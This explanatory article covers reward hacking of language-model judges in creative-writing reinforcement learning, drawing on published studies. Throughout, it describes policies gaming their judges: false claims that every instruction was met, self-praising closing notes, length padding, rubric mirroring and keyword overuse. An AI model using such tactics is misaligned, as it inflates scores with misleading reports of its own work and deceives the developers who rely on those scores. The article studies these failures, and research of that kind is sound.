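# Reward Hacking of Language-Model Judges in Creative Writing Training

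## What does it mean to train a writing model against a model judge?

Developers can train a language model to write fiction, poetry and other creative work by reinforcement learning. The model writes something, a scorer rates it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that text like the highly rated text becomes more probable. The scorer is often a second language model, called the judge. Some of the judge's errors are systematic, and the writing model can learn to produce text that triggers them. The result is reward hacking, in which the writing model's scores rise while its writing stays the same or gets worse.

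The model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here, each action is a whole draft. The score that training maximises is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the quality the developers want.

### Why a story has no answer key

A computer can check answers to mathematics and programming problems. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes training a writing model at Alibaba, gives the reward for such a task as plus one if the model's answer is equivalent to the known answer and minus one if it is not. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the same approach for a general-purpose model. Its developers had the model put mathematical answers in a box where a rule could find them, and ran its code against test cases. For questions with no definite right answer, including creative writing,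 they used a learned reward model instead. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) uses the common names for these two classes, verifiable and non-verifiable tasks, and puts aesthetics and creativity in the second.

A program can check some properties of creative writing, such as a story's word count or whether a sonnet has fourteen lines. But these checks don't measure how good the writing is, since a bad sonnet can also have fourteen lines.

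Human readers would be the natural scorers, but their main drawbacks are price and speed. Lambert's regularly updated textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), estimates that in 2026 one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more and one from a language model costs less than a cent. Jia and colleagues mention groups of 16 drafts per prompt. At that size, 10,000 prompts would produce 160,000 drafts, which would cost $160,000 or more to score with human readers and less than $1,600 with a model. Developers also cannot collect the scores in advance, because the policy changes at every step and its next drafts do not exist yet. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, add that labelling writing as good or bad takes expertise, which raises the price further.

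### What kinds of judge there are

The older kind is a scalar reward model. Developers collect pairs of texts in which people have marked one as better, then train a model to give each text a number, with the higher number going to the preferred text. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a reader preferring text *a* to text *b* depends only on the difference between their numbers:

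$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

The judge outputs only one number. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) criticizes existing story reward models for not explaining why one story is better than another.

A generative judge is a language model, often an ordinary chatbot given instructions, that writes out its assessment. Lambert reprints a well-known set of instructions from MT-Bench, an early chatbot evaluation. They tell the model to compare two answers for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, to explain its view briefly, and not to let length influence its judgment. A judge may not be able to follow that last instruction. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) points out that in standard training only the final score reaches the policy. The explanation goes unused, although it seems to carry more information than the score.

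Judges can also be pointwise, scoring one draft at a time, or pairwise, choosing the better of two. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained both kinds on paragraphs by language models and expert-edited versions of them, with the pointwise models rating each paragraph from 1 to 10. Pairwise preferences have to be converted into rewards. Jia and colleagues do this by drawing one draft at random from the group and comparing the others with it, giving plus one for a win and minus one otherwise. A preference is only relative, so one of two bad drafts still wins. Chakrabarty and colleagues make the same complaint about human labelling, where annotators typically may not answer "neither".

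Either sort of judge may work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The first item requires exactly five distinct artifacts, and the fifth requires the answer to convey "a sense of intrigue and mystery". Both are labelled "hard rule", although whether an answer meets the fifth is a matter of judgment. The judge's instructions in *Writing-Zero* list four general criteria: following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness. None of them concerns prose. The judge has to invent further criteria for each request, and any literary criteria have to be among those.

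### One training step, with numbers

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, a 2026 paper, used a simple prompt to write an engaging, creative and original short story of 1,000 words. The policy writes several stories for the same prompt, which differ because each token is drawn at random from the probabilities the model computes. The judge scores each story. The algorithm converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each story scored than the others. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make tokens in above-average stories more probable and tokens in below-average stories less probable. The process repeats with the next prompt.

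A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the company DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematics. For a group of *G* drafts with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of draft *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and the draft's contribution to the update is roughly proportional to $A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$. The second factor is the direction in the space of parameters θ that makes draft $y_i$ more probable for prompt *x*. The advantage determines whether the update goes that way or the opposite way, and how far.

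Suppose the judge gives the group's four drafts 6, 6, 6 and 8. The mean is 6.5. The squared deviations are 0.25 three times and 2.25 once, which average 0.75, so the standard deviation is about 0.87. The three lower drafts get −0.5 / 0.87, or −0.58, and the fourth gets 1.5 / 0.87, or +1.73.

Now suppose that the four stories are equally good, and that the fourth got its extra two points only because it ends with a sentence praising the story, such as a claim that it captures the fragile beauty of memory.

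| Draft | Worth of the story | Bonus for closing praise | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 | +1.73 |

GRPO applies a draft's advantage to every token in it. The opening of the fourth story, its characters' names and its plot all get the same +1.73 as the closing sentence, while three equally good stories become less likely. On a single prompt, the update therefore reinforces many features that have nothing to do with the score. Over hundreds of prompts, the names and plots vary, and the updates to them tend to cancel out. The closing praise recurs with a positive advantage each time, so the policy learns to end stories by praising them.

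If this continues until all four drafts end with praise, the scores are 8, 8, 8 and 8. The average has risen from 6.5 to 8, but no story has improved. The habit is also hard to lose now, because if one draft happens to leave out the praise, the scores become 8, 8, 8 and 6, and that draft gets an advantage of −1.73.

When drafts otherwise tie, dividing by the standard deviation gives a slight bias in the judge the same effect as a large one. If the praise adds 0.2 points instead of 2, the scores are 6, 6, 6 and 6.2. The mean is 6.05, the standard deviation is 0.087, and the advantages are still −0.58 and +1.73. *LLM-as-a-Coach* observes that many satisfactory answers may tie at the maximum score. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division because dividing gives extra weight to groups with little spread. In that variant, the praising draft would get +1.5 when the praise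 adds 2 points and only +0.15 when it adds 0.2. The drawback for mathematics is that dropping the division also weakens the signal from hard problems where only a few answers are right.

Most such training adds a brake, the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

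where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before training, and β sets the strength of the brake. A draft is expensive if the reference model would hardly ever have written it. That is useful against gibberish and runs of odd characters. It should help less against a closing compliment, if the starting model already writes one now and then. Not every algorithm has the brake, either: DAPO, a descendant of GRPO, has no such term in the form that Jia and colleagues give.

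### What a judge's score contains

The praised story shows a score with two ingredients, the worth of the story and a bonus for something else. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the general case with three:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

*J* is the judge's score for draft *y*, $r_{\text{true}}$ is the draft's true quality, *B* is the total effect of the judge's biases, and ε is noise. Reward hacking is then a statement about how the averages move over training time *t*:

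$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathbb{E}[B] > 0 \quad \text{while} \quad \frac{d}{dt}\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{true}}] \le 0$$

In words, the policy gets more and more of its score from the judge's errors while the writing stays the same or gets worse. The four-draft example meets the definition: average bias rose from 0.5 to 2 while average quality stayed at 6. Bias can cause this only if it differs between drafts. A judge that scores every draft two points too high does no harm under GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean removes the excess. For the same reason, the rubric in the short-story experiment, written so that a cheap judge could imitate an expert one, was designed to make the two agree on advantages rather than absolute scores.

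*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a different definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues, for proxies that correlate with true reward under the reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The two definitions can disagree about a run in which the stories first get much better and then somewhat worse. The decline is hacking under Wang and colleagues' definition if bias grew during it, but not under Laidlaw and colleagues' if the stories still end up better than they began. Wang and colleagues' definition seems more useful for creative writing, since a developer wants to know when to stop training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this pattern, in which high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training but stops doing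 so once the policy's outputs have moved away from the kind of text on which the proxy was reliable.

Reward hacking also occurs outside fiction. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a model known for mathematical reasoning, describes reward hacking with a reward model for helpfulness. The developers could see the damage because performance on complex reasoning tasks fell, but a model trained to write fiction has no comparable measure.

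True quality in fiction can't be observed directly, partly because every instrument for measuring it is another fallible judge. Chakrabarty and colleagues gathered 4,729 judgements of writing quality, most of them from experts, and asked leading models of early 2025 to predict them without any examples. The models scored below chance or a few points above it. In one case, a model preferred a machine-written paragraph to a passage by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux and praised the machine's version for its emotional depth. Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a judge to watch a policy find them, but they still had to use the same judge's score without the planted bias as a stand-in for quality.

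The deeper reason is that $r_{\text{true}}$ may not be a single number. Two attentive readers can disagree about a story without either being mistaken, so someone has to decide whose reading counts before $r_{\text{true}}$ can be given a value.

### Noise and taste are different problems

A noisy judge is inaccurate but not exploitable. If the judge again scores four equally good drafts, but gives two extra points to one of them at random, each draft has a one-in-four chance of +1.73 and a three-in-four chance of −0.58, which average to zero. Individual updates are wrong, but they don't consistently reward any feature of the text, so noise mainly slows training down. A biased judge gives the extra points to the same feature every time. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while data from models has low noise and high bias. Lambert also mentions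 that a model judge is commonly made steadier by turning off the randomness in its output. This reduces the noise, ε, but doesn't change the bias, *B*.

The distinction is less clear when a reward model learns from noisy labels. Training can turn random labeling errors into consistent scoring errors, which a policy can exploit. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) is consistent with this account. Its experiments selected the highest-scoring of many answers, with no further training. Hacking could appear with clean labels, but it was more pronounced with noisy labels and more apparent when the reward model had less data.

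Taste is the harder case. A judge might score lush, metaphor-laden prose highly because the readers whose preferences it learned enjoy such prose. A policy that learns to write this way is then producing what those readers want. A critic who finds the result unbearable may be right about the prose, but the objection is to the choice of readers, whose taste the judge has measured correctly. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) states that preferences from non-expert annotators cannot certify expert quality. Replacing the annotators, unlike fixing a bug in the judge, could change what the policy aims at.

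Developers can test fairly cleanly whether the two points for the closing compliment reflect bias or quality by removing the sentence and showing both versions to the readers the judge stands in for. If those readers see no loss, the two points were bias. This test doesn't work for lush prose, because the lushness runs through every line and can't be removed without changing the story. That is one reason critics and developers still argue over whether the prose that judges favour reflects a flaw in the scoring or what most readers like.

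## How do length, self-praise and echoing the rubric raise the score?

Real models also produce compliments like the one that closes the four-draft example. Jia and colleagues report that writing models trained with reward models often add long justifications of how perfectly the text meets the request, even when it doesn't, which they call over-explanation. These models also tend to write too much, because reward models often score longer answers higher.

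Jia and colleagues measured both habits on an internal set of creative writing requests. Two of their policies started from the same pretrained model, but one was trained against a scalar reward model and the other against a pairwise generative judge. A third model had learned from example answers, without reinforcement learning.

| Model | Mean length | Of which explanation | Share | WritingBench | In-house test |
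|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar-trained policy | 1,872 | 417 | 22% | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Pairwise-trained policy | 1,292 | 58 | 4% | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Supervised model | 1,251 | 125 | 10% | 8.56 | 3.31 |

The scalar-trained policy's replies were 580 units longer than the pairwise-trained policy's, and 359 of those units were redundant explanation. The writing itself was also longer. The two policies were also trained with different algorithms, so the judge may not account for the whole gap. The lengths have no stated unit. They could be characters or tokens, since the data are mostly Chinese, but the shares are the same either way.

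The last two columns show conflicting results for the scalar-trained policy. During training, some of its replies turned into gibberish that Jia and colleagues call largely unreadable. Yet it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark on which a language model grades many kinds of writing. That was the highest score of any model they tested, above DeepSeek-R1's 8.55. On the in-house test, the policy scored well below the other two models in the table. Jia and colleagues crossed out the 8.87 in their results as possibly inflated by reward hacking.

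The in-house scores also come from a model, which Jia and colleagues trained on human preferences between replies to the same test requests. They say the model agrees closely with human judgement but give no figure, and they don't say how many of the final replies were unreadable. Still, a benchmark that ranks this policy first plainly fails to detect some of its flaws.

The scalar reward model also did better on the usual test, which is to pick the piece of creative writing that people preferred from a pair. It was right 64.7% of the time, against 57.5% for the pairwise judge. Such pairs probably contain little text optimized to fool a judge, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to how well a judge will resist reward hacking during training.

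The damage was smaller when training started from the supervised model. People compared replies from the scalar-trained and pairwise-trained versions of that model on 166 requests. They preferred the pairwise version 28 times and the scalar version 18 times, and saw no clear difference on the other 120.

### Why longer answers win

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that judges respond to what the extra words contain. They split the quality that a judge *e* sees in answer *z* to instruction *x* into two parts:

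$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

*D* is desirability, which covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. *H* is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it as conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the answer is to predict from the instruction. The answer with the higher *Q* wins the comparison, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

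To test the effect of length, Hu and colleagues had a late-2023 version of GPT-4 compare answers to 805 general instructions. GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers, so an answer of the same quality should win 50% of the time. When the researchers pasted each answer three times in a row, the win rate fell below 50%. The repetition added no information and made the text less consistent. Long answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. But answers that covered every relevant aspect thoroughly beat the originals, and the originals beat concise versions. Just prompting GPT-4 for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised its win rate from 50% to 70.16%.

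A policy gains nothing by repeating itself to a judge like this, but it can gain by adding more material. Jia and colleagues reprint a request for the text of a farewell card for a cat that had lived with its owner for 15 years. The scalar-trained model wrote four cards in different styles, which some owners might like, and the pairwise-trained model wrote the one requested.

*Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write jokes scored by GPT-4.1. The policy began adding "bonus jokes" after the main one, and the judge rewarded them. One joke with an added tiny alien spaceship got 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality, which the author thought far too generous.

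Whether this counts as bias depends on the reader. People also like detailed answers to many questions, and Hu and colleagues count the extra information as part of an answer's quality. But in one of their examples, a question about whether a certain tweet was offensive, GPT-4 as judge preferred an answer of well over 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

The scheme fits fiction less well because a short story can depend on what it leaves out. A paragraph that explains a character's childhood may add information but ruin the ending. Entropy is also an awkward measure here because gibberish is very hard to predict and would count as rich in information. Only its low desirability would lower its quality score, so a judge that missed that the text made no sense would treat it as long and informative. This may partly explain why WritingBench scored the policy with unreadable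 output so high, but nobody has tested it.

### Self-praise

Another request reprinted by Jia and colleagues asks for a message to a friend who has just been through a breakup, using food metaphors and never mentioning the breakup. The scalar-trained model labels its message as emotionally intelligent comfort. It then adds an analysis of the metaphors, claiming that the text strikes the right balance between empathy and respect for boundaries. The judge scores the label and analysis along with the message, though the friend would never see them. The pairwise-trained model writes only the message. For the cat's card, however, both models end with notes on their design. In its notes, the scalar-trained model explains that stressing the 15 years brings out the depth of feeling the owner had asked for.

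Scalar and generative judges may reward a draft that explains or praises itself for different reasons. A scalar reward model will score explanations higher if the preferred answers in its training data explained themselves more often than the rejected ones. That would be a reasonable lesson from ordinary chat, where an explanation can help. A generative judge writes its verdict after reading the draft, so a sentence claiming that the draft meets every requirement can influence the verdict. Unless the judge checks that claim against the rest of the draft, the claim can count as evidence.

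A false assertion can raise the score a lot. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes training a model to follow complicated instructions, with a reward of one if the answer passes every criterion and zero otherwise. If an answer fails only one criterion, persuading the judge that it passed raises the reward from zero to one. In early runs, the policy began inserting claims such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the judge.

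Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, measured how much such claims can raise scores on science questions. They fine-tuned a model on answers that a stronger model had written using the rubric, then trained it by reinforcement learning on a judge's rubric scores. After 600 steps, a phrase search flagged 75.2% of its answers for mentioning the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers with instructions to give no credit for claims alone. The model's average score across all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The flagged answers accounted for the whole drop, losing about 0.57 each on average.

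One question asked for the derivation of a formula in statistical physics. The flagged policy wrote that its answer presents the count first and then derives the distribution, and that it is at least 7,000 words long. It ended by writing that the answer "meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave it a perfect 1.000. A second policy, which had been prepared for reinforcement learning differently, wrote out the equations and got 0.648. The size of the effect is uncertain because the stricter instructions may have lowered scores in general. The search flagged only 1.7% of the second policy's answers, and its average barely changed, but too few of its answers were regraded to rule out a general drop.

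The equivalent in fiction would be a synopsis that praises a story instead of telling it. A commenter on the post described a variant of the joke experiment that came close to this, in which models were rewarded for the least funny joke. One model wrote a punchline of meaningless syllables, then explained that the joke was bad because of its stale "to get to the other side" ending, which the joke didn't contain. The judge, o4-mini, gave the answer 10 out of 10 for unfunniness. That score may well be right, since gibberish isn't funny, but the answer got full marks even though its explanation didn't match the joke.

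Learning to praise itself can also make a model worse at writing. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge and tested the resulting policies on WritingBench. Policies trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 3.9 and 3.3, against 4.4 and 4.1 for policies trained on the same data without the bonus. WritingBench did not reward self-praise, although it did rank an unreadable policy first.

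### Naming the criterion instead of meeting it

Keyword stuffing means filling a text with words that the judge associates with high scores. Rubric mirroring is a special case in which the words come from the judge's criteria. Suppose that a rubric asks for sensory detail and a theme of forgiveness. A policy could write:

> Rich sensory detail filled the kitchen: the smell of tea, the sound of the kettle, the warmth of the cup. Ruth looked at her brother, and the theme of forgiveness ran through everything they said.

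Compare:

> The kettle had boiled dry before Martin knocked, and the kitchen smelled of hot metal. He had sold their mother's piano without asking. Ruth gave him the good cup and took the chipped one.

The second version meets both criteria, but the judge has to infer the forgiveness from who gets which cup. With the first version, the judge can match words in the criteria to words in the story. A careful judge would still fail the first version because it is so blatant. A milder form would be harder to catch, such as Ruth reflecting, as she pours, that forgiving someone is a way of setting down a weight. This also names the theme, but plenty of human writers do the same, and a phrase search for mentions of the rubric would miss it.

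Developers do train story models on rubrics. *POLARIS* (2026), a project on long stories by small models, uses a leading language model to score each draft on several dimensions of quality and cite evidence from the text. A judge that had to cite a passage as evidence of forgiveness would find one faster in the first version of Ruth's story.

The policy usually never sees the rubric, but it can still learn to echo one, partly because the same criteria recur across prompts. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that large sets of rubrics contain many generic items, such as "well-organized". A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy that item whatever the content, and every prompt that has the item reinforces the trick. A general rubric for stories would reinforce such tricks even more consistently. For example, if every story earns credit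 for sensory detail, the policy can learn to open every story by describing a smell.

Models have a strong incentive to guess what the rubric contains. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that showing a model the grading criteria raised its score far more than training without them did. They gave an untrained model medical questions, and three strong judges scored its answers 0.25 without the criteria and 0.75 with them. Training a model that couldn't see the criteria, with a weak judge giving the reward, never raised the score above 0.38.

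A policy can start overusing a keyword even when there is no rubric. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to write short stories for 12,414 prompts. The reward came from a scalar reward model trained on human preferences between stories. The reward kept rising through 200 training steps, while the policy's score on a separate creative writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all of the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. It isn't clear whether the reward model favoured the word itself or space adventures in general.

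This is the most direct evidence from fiction that a policy can settle on one trick and use it everywhere. The decline in quality is less certain because a language model also scores that benchmark. But the problem is visible without a judge, since the stories for thousands of unrelated prompts all turn to galactic themes.

### When the judge misreads the rubric

A high rubric score can be wrong because the judge gives credit that the criteria don't allow, or because the criteria leave something out. In an ICML study, Mahmoud and colleagues separated these two causes. They used medical and science questions, so their results apply to fiction only by analogy.

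To isolate the judge's errors, the researchers kept the rubrics fixed and compared judges. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, gave the reward in one set of runs, and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger one, gave it in another. Three of the strongest models of the time served as reference judges and checked the same answers against the same criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly received credit, and they counted a new credit as wrong if all three reference judges rejected it.

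With the weaker judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures are probably underestimates, because a new credit counted as wrong only when all three reference judges agreed that the credited content was missing.

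Yang and colleagues found the same divergence in a separate medical experiment. The training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score for the same answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by the type of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when only some were met. A story judge might give full credit for an ending that is "surprising but prepared for" when it is only surprising. In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. A story judge might credit a character with a change of heart because the mood of the last page suggests one, although the character never does anything differently. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely, accepting a related idea or the right general topic. This is how Ruth's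 kitchen "full of sensory detail" would get credit.

The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. These proportions also hardly changed during training, as the policy gained more from the same few weaknesses. This suggests that the same tricks would be used on a better judge but would work less often.

*Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1* gives an example of loose matching in creative writing. When the judge was first asked only how funny each joke was, the policy recited well-known jokes. A more detailed rubric that also rewarded originality turned the jokes into strings of absurdities, apparently because GPT-4.1 scored randomness as originality. The absurdity persisted when the judge was then asked for a single humour score that took originality into account. The final winner begins with a cat and a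 laser pointer, moves on to wizardry, a portal to a "Realm of Snacks" and unionizing mice, and ends with a LinkedIn message sent by accident.

The score also changed when one commenter reworded the prompt. The commenter first asked another model, Claude, to rate the winning joke, and it gave a 6 out of 10. When told that it would see many jokes, good and bad, and had to be completely honest, Claude gave the joke a 3 and reasonably explained why it wasn't coherent. But someone else who tried the same approach still got a 7. These are single ratings of one joke, so they show only that the score was unstable.

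### When the rubric leaves things out

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the three reference judges compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with answers from the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they rated overall quality directly, without the rubric.

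In ratings made without the rubric, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall rating fell by 1.02.

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about being correct or leaving something out carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same question from different points in training, longer ones met more of the inclusion criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length made no difference to the others. A rubric can therefore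 produce length bias even if the judge has none, because each added passage is another chance to meet a criterion and almost nothing in the rubric counts against it.

Mahmoud and colleagues call this a correlation, and the comparison has other limits. They instructed the judges rating without the rubric to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. This is sensible for medicine, but it biases the comparison against a model that has learned to write long answers. The preference was also weaker on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, where the judges without the rubric chose the untrained model on 57% of the prompts for which both ratings produced a winner. No human readers took part in these comparisons.

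Factual correctness matters less in fiction, but the criteria could easily be imbalanced in the same way. Asking for a vivid setting, a distinctive voice and a twist is much easier than listing every way a story can be tedious, so a policy that adds a second twist and a third description of the setting may lose no points. The rubric in *POLARIS* penalises some known faults through three negative dimensions, based on comparisons between model-written and human-written stories. But Baldo and colleagues observe that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. The same limit applies to the faults it penalises.

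## Why do judges reward ornate prose, even when it makes no sense?

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* advertised a model that could write with literary depth and rhythm. The same month, Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, published a critique of GPT-5's fiction. Its sentences sounded literary, but many of the metaphors had no meaning that a reader could work out. Heilig suggested that training had optimised GPT-5 for text that other language models would rate highly, which made its writing less coherent to people.

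That can only be right if language models do rate such prose highly, and Heilig went on to test whether they do.

### The rating experiment

*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a 2026 AFP article in The Star, describes Heilig's tests. Heilig began with three deliberately flat sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera, then wrote increasingly far-fetched variants by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. GPT models rated each variant out of 10 for literary quality, and Heilig repeated the tests many times.

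Heilig tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time. They consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on, which makes a model work through a problem in text before it answers. The article doesn't include scores or the number of trials, so readers can't tell how large the effect was or whether reasoning reduced it.

Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and had GPT evaluate them. The nonsense made some evaluations more favorable and others less so, which shows that its effect isn't limited to judgments of style.

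A higher rating for a variant shows bias only if the writing hasn't improved enough to deserve it. The original is flat and factual, and many readers could reasonably prefer a version with some imagery, such as wet neon, so a higher score for a mildly decorated variant is weak evidence of bias. The extreme variants are much better evidence, because it is hard to argue that they improve on the original.

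### What fails in the metaphor

One of the most extreme variants, which GPT rated highly, begins: "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum."

Götterdämmerung means the twilight of the gods and is the title of a Wagner opera. A corpus can be a body, which could bleed, or a collection of texts. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from some data, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the data. Nothing flows through a hash, so it can't be a wound. A generous reader might still make sense of the phrase by taking the corpus as text and the bleeding as loss, because nobody can get the words back once they go into the hash.

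The next words contradict that reading. In theology, the eschaton is the end of the world. Here it collects in a pool, as blood would, so "corpus" has to mean a body again. The pool lies in a void, which has no floor, and the void lies beneath a hum, which is a sound. A reader can make sense of each phrase only by dropping the meaning that made sense of the phrase before it. The man, the street and the camera have also disappeared, so there is no scene for the images to describe.

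A strange image can still make sense. In *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (2020), people judged short anonymous fragments of novels. Several picked the same sentence as highly literary, in which a woman brings out the "zen of dumb objects, from which she blows the names off like chaff". This is at least as odd as the hash, but its words all support one idea, seeing things without the words for them. Chaff is the light husk that the wind carries away from the grain, so the names are the husk and the objects are the grain. An object without its name is "dumb" in the old sense of speechless.

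The two sentences look similar. Both mix abstract and physical words, and both take some effort to read. A judge can only tell them apart by trying to work out what they mean.

A poem can be good, however, without making much sense. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), readers rated Czech poems by people and by a language model. Modern poems by people averaged 1.61 for making sense, compared with 2.49 for modern poems by the model. The modern human poems scored no better than human nonsense verse, which averaged 1.71. A judge that marked down whatever it couldn't paraphrase would therefore mark down a lot of real poetry.

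### Ornate words as a shortcut

The simplest explanation of Heilig's result is that judges respond to surface markers. Heilig's variants added rare words, myth and bodily imagery, which appear more often in writing that critics call literary. A model that has learned this association can reward such words whether or not they serve a purpose in the text.

People also rely on surface features to judge whether writing is literary. Participants in the *Literary Taste Test* commonly explained their choices by saying that elaborate and sophisticated language seemed more literary. Some called one fragment non-literary because it mentioned a soccer player.

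Researchers had noticed a general version of this problem in judges before GPT-5. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a 2024 paper by Feuer and colleagues, found that judges' preferences did not track separate measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following, and that judges gave style more weight than factual accuracy. The paper studied earlier judges and chatbot answers, so it serves better as background to Heilig's result than as evidence about how current models judge fiction.

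*What is Good?* (2026) later used a judge's written reasoning to identify its standards for prose, then tested those standards by altering texts. Plainer vocabulary lowered a text's score by about 0.41 points, while damage to its structure or voice lowered it far more. If the same is true of Heilig's judges, fancy words alone may not explain much of the effect. It's possible that the nonsense scored well because it has a very distinct voice, while the passage about the man in the rain has none. Such a voice is also a surface marker, though it is harder to isolate than a word list.

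*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) provides similar evidence. It compared stories by two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with stories by their non-reasoning counterparts, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The judge preferred the reasoning models' stories, even though GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's and the reasoning models' vocabulary was slightly less varied. A judge that simply rewarded long sentences and a wide vocabulary should have preferred the non-reasoning models' stories.

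The same comparison counts against another simple explanation, that judges prefer familiar text. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. A perplexity of 16 means that, on average, the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if 16 tokens were equally likely. The researchers measured it with Llama 3.1 70B, which they also used as a judge.

| Family | Reasoning model | Non-reasoning model |
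|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 16.3 | GPT-4o: 9.5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: 8.9 | DeepSeek-V3: 5.1 |

The reasoning model's story was less predictable in all 60 pairs, so a judge that preferred familiar text would have chosen the other story. This makes familiarity an unlikely explanation for the judges' preferences. The stories were not nonsense, though, so the result doesn't show that judges like incoherence.

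### Images that nobody checks

A second explanation is that the judge never checks whether an image refers to anything. It generates an interpretation of a strange phrase, then scores the text as if the text had expressed that interpretation.

Bajohr (2026), in *Probabilistische Intuition*, an essay on how people read machine-written text, describes a 2023 blog post, written largely or wholly by a language model, that missed the joke in a 1978 panel of the comic strip *Nancy*. In the panel, the boy Sluggo holds up a tin of bait and explains in a thick Bronx accent that his employer pays him in "woims", meaning worms. The post considered whether "woims" was a Reddit in-joke or a blend of "warm coins". It then cited Umberto Eco on poetic ambiguity and suggested that the word lets readers bring in their own struggles with work and identity. Bajohr adds that current models decode "woims" without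 much trouble. But they can't decode an eschaton pooling in a void in the same way, because that image has no correct reading.

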